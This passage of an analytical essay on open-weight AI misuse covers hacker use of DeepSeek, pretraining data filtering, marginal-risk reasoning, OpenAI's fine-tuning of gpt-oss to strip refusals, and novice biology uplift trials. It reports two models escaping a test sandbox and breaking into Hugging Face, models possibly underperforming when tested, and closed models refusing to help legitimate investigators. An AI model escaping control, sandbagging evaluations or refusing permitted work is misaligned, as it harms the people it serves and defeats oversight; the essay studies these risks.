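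TeamT5's explanation of why hackers favour DeepSeek supports part of the objection. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Western models were highly sought after but that their stricter safeguards took much more effort to get round. Safeguards evidently affect which model hackers choose, even if they don't stop the most determined. Cost also affects their choice. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. The best open model may therefore be much more capable than the one hackers are using.

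Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili* reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found a Chinese criminal trying to automate a whole attack with DeepSeek running inside an open-source agent. The agent looked for vulnerable servers, chose targets, and fetched and tried exploits published by others, without its operator's input. The reported attempts failed, but the agent did in minutes what normally takes a person many hours, and such attempts cost so little that they are easy to repeat.

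### Comparing open and closed misuse

People misuse closed models as well. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an espionage campaign had used its model Claude. ITPro reports that Google's security researchers found groups backed by China, Iran and North Korea using the closed model Gemini to research victims, write phishing emails and plan attacks. The researchers also found malware that queried Gemini as it ran and received code for the next stage of the attack. The Chinese groups TeamT5 reported on used ChatGPT and Claude alongside DeepSeek.

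The number of published cases is a poor measure of whether open or closed models are misused more. Google found its cases because Gemini runs on Google's computers, whereas no one else sees the requests that a hacker makes to a model on his own machine. Suppose that 100 groups misuse closed models and 100 misuse open ones. If providers catch 20 of the groups using closed models and outside investigators catch two of those using open ones, the published record will contain ten closed cases for every open one, although misuse is equally common.

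Companies also decide which cases to publish. A provider may want to show that its monitoring works, and it has less reason to publicize cases it missed for a year. When Google found two of the groups, it disabled the accounts and other assets they were using. A report on misuse of a closed model often describes activity that the provider has at least interrupted. TeamT5 could publish what it knew about DeepSeek, but it had no way to end anyone's access.

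Evidence that doesn't come from providers can reduce the bias. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, a study for the security group Cisco Talos, Biasini (2026) analysed prompts recovered from attackers' own computers. The attackers were using cloud tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so the prompts don't provide the missing evidence about models that people run themselves. Investigators could collect the same kind of evidence for local models, but it would come mostly from attackers who are careless about what they leave on their machines.

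Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off escaped onto the internet and broke into the company. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that leading Western closed models then refused to help reconstruct the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead analyzed more than 17,000 logged events with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

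Nvidia cited the episode as proof that defenders need open models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that he had never wanted to ban them, but that open access might equally favour attackers in fields where attack is much easier than defence. He wanted the decision on each model to rest on rigorous testing before release. Hugging Face's experience shows that a model that never refuses has legitimate uses. A closed developer could meet some of that need by giving investigators a less restricted version, provided it had vetted them before the emergency. Amodei's tests would have to account for tools that people build after release.

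### Removing dangerous text before training

EleutherAI's answer to the misuse objection is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. If safeguards fail because the model still has the knowledge, leaving that knowledge out should make them last longer. Stella Biderman, who had made the case for open models to the US Senate forum, first proposed this idea, and O'Brien and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance*.

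They chose biology that might help someone make a weapon, and filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program checked every document against a list of specialist terms. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight through.
2. A small language model read the rest and removed those that seemed to be about dangerous biology.

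The second stage used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped this stage and discarded everything the word list had caught. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered text.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another test that never showed the model the options together. Filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on dangerous biology, and the researchers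 saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on Wikipedia text, which had undone Circuit Breaking, did not give them this knowledge.

Later work has both extended and questioned this result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the ability was harder to restore in larger models, which is encouraging because the worry is about large models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by suppressing medical knowledge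 during training. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining as a filtered one to match a model trained on all the data. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and argue that their resistance is not simply a result of the missing knowledge, so leaving text out does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

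O'Brien and colleagues report limits to filtering. A filtered model can still use a dangerous passage if someone puts it in the prompt. Circuit Breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may not add much. The models in the study were small and fairly weak, and doing well on a multiple-choice test is very different from being able to make a weapon.

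Filtering also seems to work for precise facts that come from a small share of the training text, but much less well for general tendencies such as abusiveness. None of the misuse described above depended on rare facts. GPT-4chan was abusive because Kilcher trained it on 134 million posts. WormGPT wrote ordinary business English. Hackers use a model's skill at programming, which its developer wants it to have. Filtering might prevent a future biological disaster, which is a good reason to do it, but it would have done very little to prevent the cases on record. Developers also can't apply it to weights that are already public.

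O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 training steps would stop a capable attacker, who could easily train for longer. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think the harder part would be finding good text to train on. The test questions and harmless biology papers they used had cost their creators over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. EleutherAI had published all of the Pile, but this time the team released its models and code and withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

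## How much difference one more release makes

When Yannic Kilcher defended publishing GPT-4chan, he asked what harm the download had made possible that older models had not. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model needs to answer the same question, because someone who misuses an open model might have managed just as well with another model, a search engine or a hired writer. The counterfactual uplift of a release, which many researchers call its marginal risk, is how much more harm people can do with it than without it.

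### Six steps, applied to a copy of GPT-2

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a procedure from computer security for estimating this uplift. Some of the 25 researchers worked at EleutherAI, Hugging Face or Meta, which publish or distribute open models. OpenGPT-2, the copy that two Brown students published in August 2019, shows how their six steps work:

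1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. For OpenGPT-2, consider a programmer who wants to flood a website with fake comments and can run a language model but not train one.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release. People already wrote fake comments by hand or from templates, and OpenAI had published its 774-million-parameter model a few days earlier.
3. Describe the existing defences. Websites had moderators and spam filters. Researchers had detectors, though none accurate enough to work alone.
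4. Look for evidence of added risk. The programmer gained only the difference between OpenAI's 774-million model and the copy. In OpenAI's credibility test, its own models of those two sizes scored almost the same. He also gained it only briefly, because Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September and OpenAI released the original in November.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the new risk. They could use the copy to train better detectors, but a forger could fine-tune it to evade them.
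6. State the uncertainties. The scores come from OpenAI's models rather than the copy, and from news stories rather than comments. Nobody measured how much labour the copy would save.

By this measure the copy added little, mainly because OpenAI had just published a model nearly as good. The students would have had a weaker case for releasing it in June, when OpenAI's largest public model was less convincing and the original was still five months from release. The timing of their release is a better defence of it than their argument that copying was easy.

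Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their own steps for assessing risk and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two cases. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without special skills make them and there were documented victims.

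Their finding on software flaws was a judgement about early 2024, when they knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for such flaws with an open model. Hackers have since used DeepSeek to write exploits, a related task. Estimates of uplift therefore need a date, and developers often make no estimate at all. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

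### A formula with invented numbers

A simple formula brings the main quantities together:

$$\text{extra harms} = M \times s \times g \times T$$

Here $M$ is the number of people who would try to misuse the model each month, and $s$ is the share of them who have no equally good alternative. The release raises their success rate by $g$. $T$ is the number of months until an equally capable model would be open anyway.

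Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people a month would try to commit some kind of fraud with the model, that 5 per cent of them have no equal alternative, and that the model raises their chance of success by two percentage points:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1 \text{ extra fraud a month.}$$

The release causes four extra frauds if somebody else would publish an equal model in four months, and 12 if that would take a year.

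The gain has to be stated in percentage points, because a relative increase doesn't show how large the change is without the starting level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks.

Several disputes over open release are about one of these quantities. EleutherAI claims that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause over 99 per cent of the harm and could train their own models, which implies that $s$ is tiny once people are weighted by the damage they do. Jack Clark's observation that misuse spread when models became easy to use is about $M$. For a model as good as the best closed ones, the open-weight lag suggests a $T$ of roughly three or four months for general ability and perhaps six or seven for hacking.

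Nobody knows these quantities well, and the errors multiply. If each of the four might be three times too high or too low, the true answer in the four-month example could be anywhere between 0.05 and 324 frauds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to narrow the range. Researchers use historical rates and expert review to estimate each step of an attack made without language models, then estimate the same steps for an attacker who has them. This should work tolerably for fraud, which happens every day. It will work much less well for a biological attack, because there are few past cases to calculate a rate from.

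The formula also treats all harms as equal, so a nuisance and an epidemic need separate calculations. It leaves out any harm that defenders use the model to prevent.

### "Someone else will publish it"

People who publish copies often say that another group would soon have done the same. This is a claim that $T$ is small, and it is often right. But it shrinks the benefits of the release too. If a release does good worth $b$ and harm worth $h$ each month, and somebody else would publish an equal model after $T$ months, then

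$$\text{net effect} = T \times (b - h).$$

The sooner another group would release a similar model, the smaller the net effect of a release, but this doesn't change whether the effect is good or bad. A release that does more harm than good each month still does so when another group is four months behind. If EleutherAI discounts the harms of GPT-NeoX-20B because larger open models followed within months, it must also take less credit for the research that people did with it.

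The calculation changes when some months matter more than others. With a model like Mythos Preview, the first months are the most dangerous, because maintainers are still making repairs. Waiting four months might prevent most of the harm and set research back by only four months. Maintainers need that time, so another group's plan to publish in four months is no reason to publish now.

This reasoning also causes a problem when everyone follows it. Suppose that 12 groups have equal models, that releasing them causes one extra fraud a month however many are public, and that nobody else will have such a model for a year. All 12 publish on the same day. Each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, because the other 11 models were available. Yet together they caused 12 frauds over the year that would not have happened if they had all waited. Unlike the unilateralist's curse,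 this doesn't require anybody to misjudge whether the model is harmful.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) advise researchers to disregard what they expect others to publish when deciding whether to publish, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, makes a moral version of this objection. It describes a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. That is true, but marginal reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Together, the two laboratories would have almost a 2 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, so each adds nearly a full percentage point and both fail the marginal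 test.

The test goes wrong when the harms overlap, as they do with equal copies of a model. A commenter on the post gave an extreme example, again with invented numbers. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first one built has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The overall risk is 89.28 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two, so each can say that it adds only 2.88 points. Those three contributions total 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the overall risk.

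Shevlane and Dafoe's rule fits groups that influence one another, such as university laboratories that share conferences and customs. If one holds back, others may too, so they are in effect choosing together. The rule fits less well when the other publisher is a company with commercial reasons to publish, in a country where the field's customs have little influence. If that company really will publish next month, a group that holds back anyway gives up a month of research and protects people for only that month. It is hard to tell which kind of rival one has, and a group that wants to publish has a motive to decide that its rivals can't be influenced.

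### How small steps add up

A second problem arises when developers release a series of models, each slightly better than the last. Suppose a rule lets them publish any model that raises a misuser's chance of success by no more than two percentage points above the best model already available. After six releases of two points each, the chance is 12 points higher than at the start. With the invented figures above, the extra frauds have risen from one a month to six, although every release followed the rule. A developer can also divide one large jump into several small ones.

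GPT-2's staged release partly followed this pattern. OpenAI justified publishing the full model partly by the small rise in credibility from the previous size, 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. The rise from the 355-million-parameter model it had published in May was 0.84 points. The advantage of staged release was that OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but each stage also made the next look like a smaller step.

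The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and proposes deciding in advance how much total risk is tolerable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparing a new model with a world without modern AI (a pre-AI baseline) from comparing it with the most dangerous models already available (a post-AI baseline). Developers have been inconsistent about saying which baseline they use. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed the lack of a shared baseline as a difficulty.

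The choice affects closed models too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies had safety policies that took competitors' models into account when assessing risk. OpenAI's policy, as of October 2025, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI had to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Microsoft's policy referred to the open-weight models then available. An open release can therefore do harm that the formula leaves out, by giving closed developers a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

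Meta's policy placed a model in its most serious category only if a threat would not come about without "this particular model". Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta would apply this condition. Under a literal reading, if two companies published equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would belong in that category.

Such comparisons also require companies to know a lot about one another. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of its thresholds, and it would know far less about a rival's model. Williams and colleagues add that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone; a company that compares the models one at a time would miss this.

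Neither baseline is enough by itself. Under a pre-AI baseline, a model's full danger would count against its developer even if an identical model had been online for a year and withholding this one would protect nobody. A post-AI baseline correctly measures the effect of that single release, but developers using it alone can approve any number of small increases in risk. They could report both figures, using the post-AI one to judge the release and the pre-AI one to track the total increase. If the total becomes too high, though, no single developer can lower it by withholding its next model.

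### When publication helps defenders more

So far the calculation has included only what misusers gain. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. In their account, attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge or cannot apply it, and defenders gain little if they already have it or if no affordable defence exists.

Some authors place the people who gain most from a release in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the research but unable to produce it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps skilled rivals. Code helps people who could not write it themselves, and weights help those who could not pay for the training.

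It makes sense to publish the details of a software flaw after giving the software's maker time to prepare. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw by themselves. OpenAI applied this reasoning to GPT-2 when it called staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan applied it too, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month and criticising OpenAI for taking several.

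But a month is enough for software because a repair is on its way. Fake text and speech exploit people's ordinary trust in one another, which is harder to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People rely on voices to recognise one another, and making them stop would be disruptive. A detector might catch the fake, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Forgers can also use a detector to filter out the fakes it catches. The GROVER team found that when it discarded the articles its detector recognised as fake, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them.

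In biology, publication can favor attackers even more. Some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and there is no vaccine for HIV. Instructions for making such a virus would help an attacker immediately, while defenders might be unable to use them to develop a defense. Publication may still be worthwhile if researchers can develop a treatment in reasonable time.

From comparisons like these, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish. Their argument about fake text was also largely theoretical, and they may have overestimated how much attackers would gain, since Clark's later impression was that such text had mattered less than OpenAI feared.

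Models that search for software flaws only partly fit this comparison. Each flaw they find can be quick to repair, which favours defenders. But publishing such a model differs from disclosing one flaw, because anyone who downloads it can look for thousands. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had repaired hardly any of the flaws it had found. Until they catch up, the case for disclosing individual flaws is a poor guide to whether the model should be public.

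### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it made one of the most detailed attempts to measure the uplift from a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an adversary with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, who could train an existing model further but not build one like it from scratch.

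They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests didn't drop. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions, in which players break into a system to retrieve hidden text.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 only once, by one point. It was generally the best of the open models, and on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's. In hacking it never beat o3, and the extra training helped little. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They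 concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

For a misuser who worries about being caught, the comparison with open models matters more than the one with o3. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests, as a stand-in for what someone could get by tricking the public version. But OpenAI could notice someone doing that and close their account. DeepSeek's weights were a much closer substitute for gpt-oss, and the release did add something compared with them.

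The study probably overstated that addition in one respect, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training. It may have understated the danger in other respects, because the training data was limited, the researchers used fairly simple tools, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the tasks an attacker would have to perform.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the decision for relying on a moving target and on OpenAI's own framework, without outside oversight. It reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, warning that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level "even without any clear step change" and advising developers to consider the total risk as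 well.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A model's score on biology questions is weak evidence of what a person could do with its help. To measure that, researchers need to compare people who have a model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, carried out in a working laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025.

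The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

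The participants had five tasks that stood in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
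|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first result is a difference of one person. The second is suggestive, but chance could explain it. People with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner and were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

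So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36 per cent of the time. The interval for the main result runs from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A starting rate of 6.6 per cent could therefore change by anything from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of nearly 11. If the same range applied to the 50 people a month in the invented example, the models might do anything from preventing two or three successes a month to adding about five.

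Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and let participants do the stages separately. They compared language models with the internet, so the result is an estimate against a pre-AI baseline and does not show what an open release adds when closed models are already available. But the models ran without filters, so participants were in much the same position as someone with an equally capable open-weight model and no safeguards.

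A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts working without models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The groups were small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical ones, and some participants had experience of testing language models.

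The two results are compatible. A model can explain a procedure or find the error in a written plan, but novices doing the physical work also have to handle cells without contaminating them and notice when something looks wrong. They may not know enough to recognise bad advice, and in the laboratory trial the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that people could gain more as they learn to use the models.

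Both studies used models from mid-2025, well behind the best of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a July review of the later evidence, still finds a large gain in access to information but a low and uncertain gain across the full chain of steps. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested and underperform. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. According to the same review, only Anthropic runs trials that measure how much a model helps experts, and outsiders cannot replicate them.
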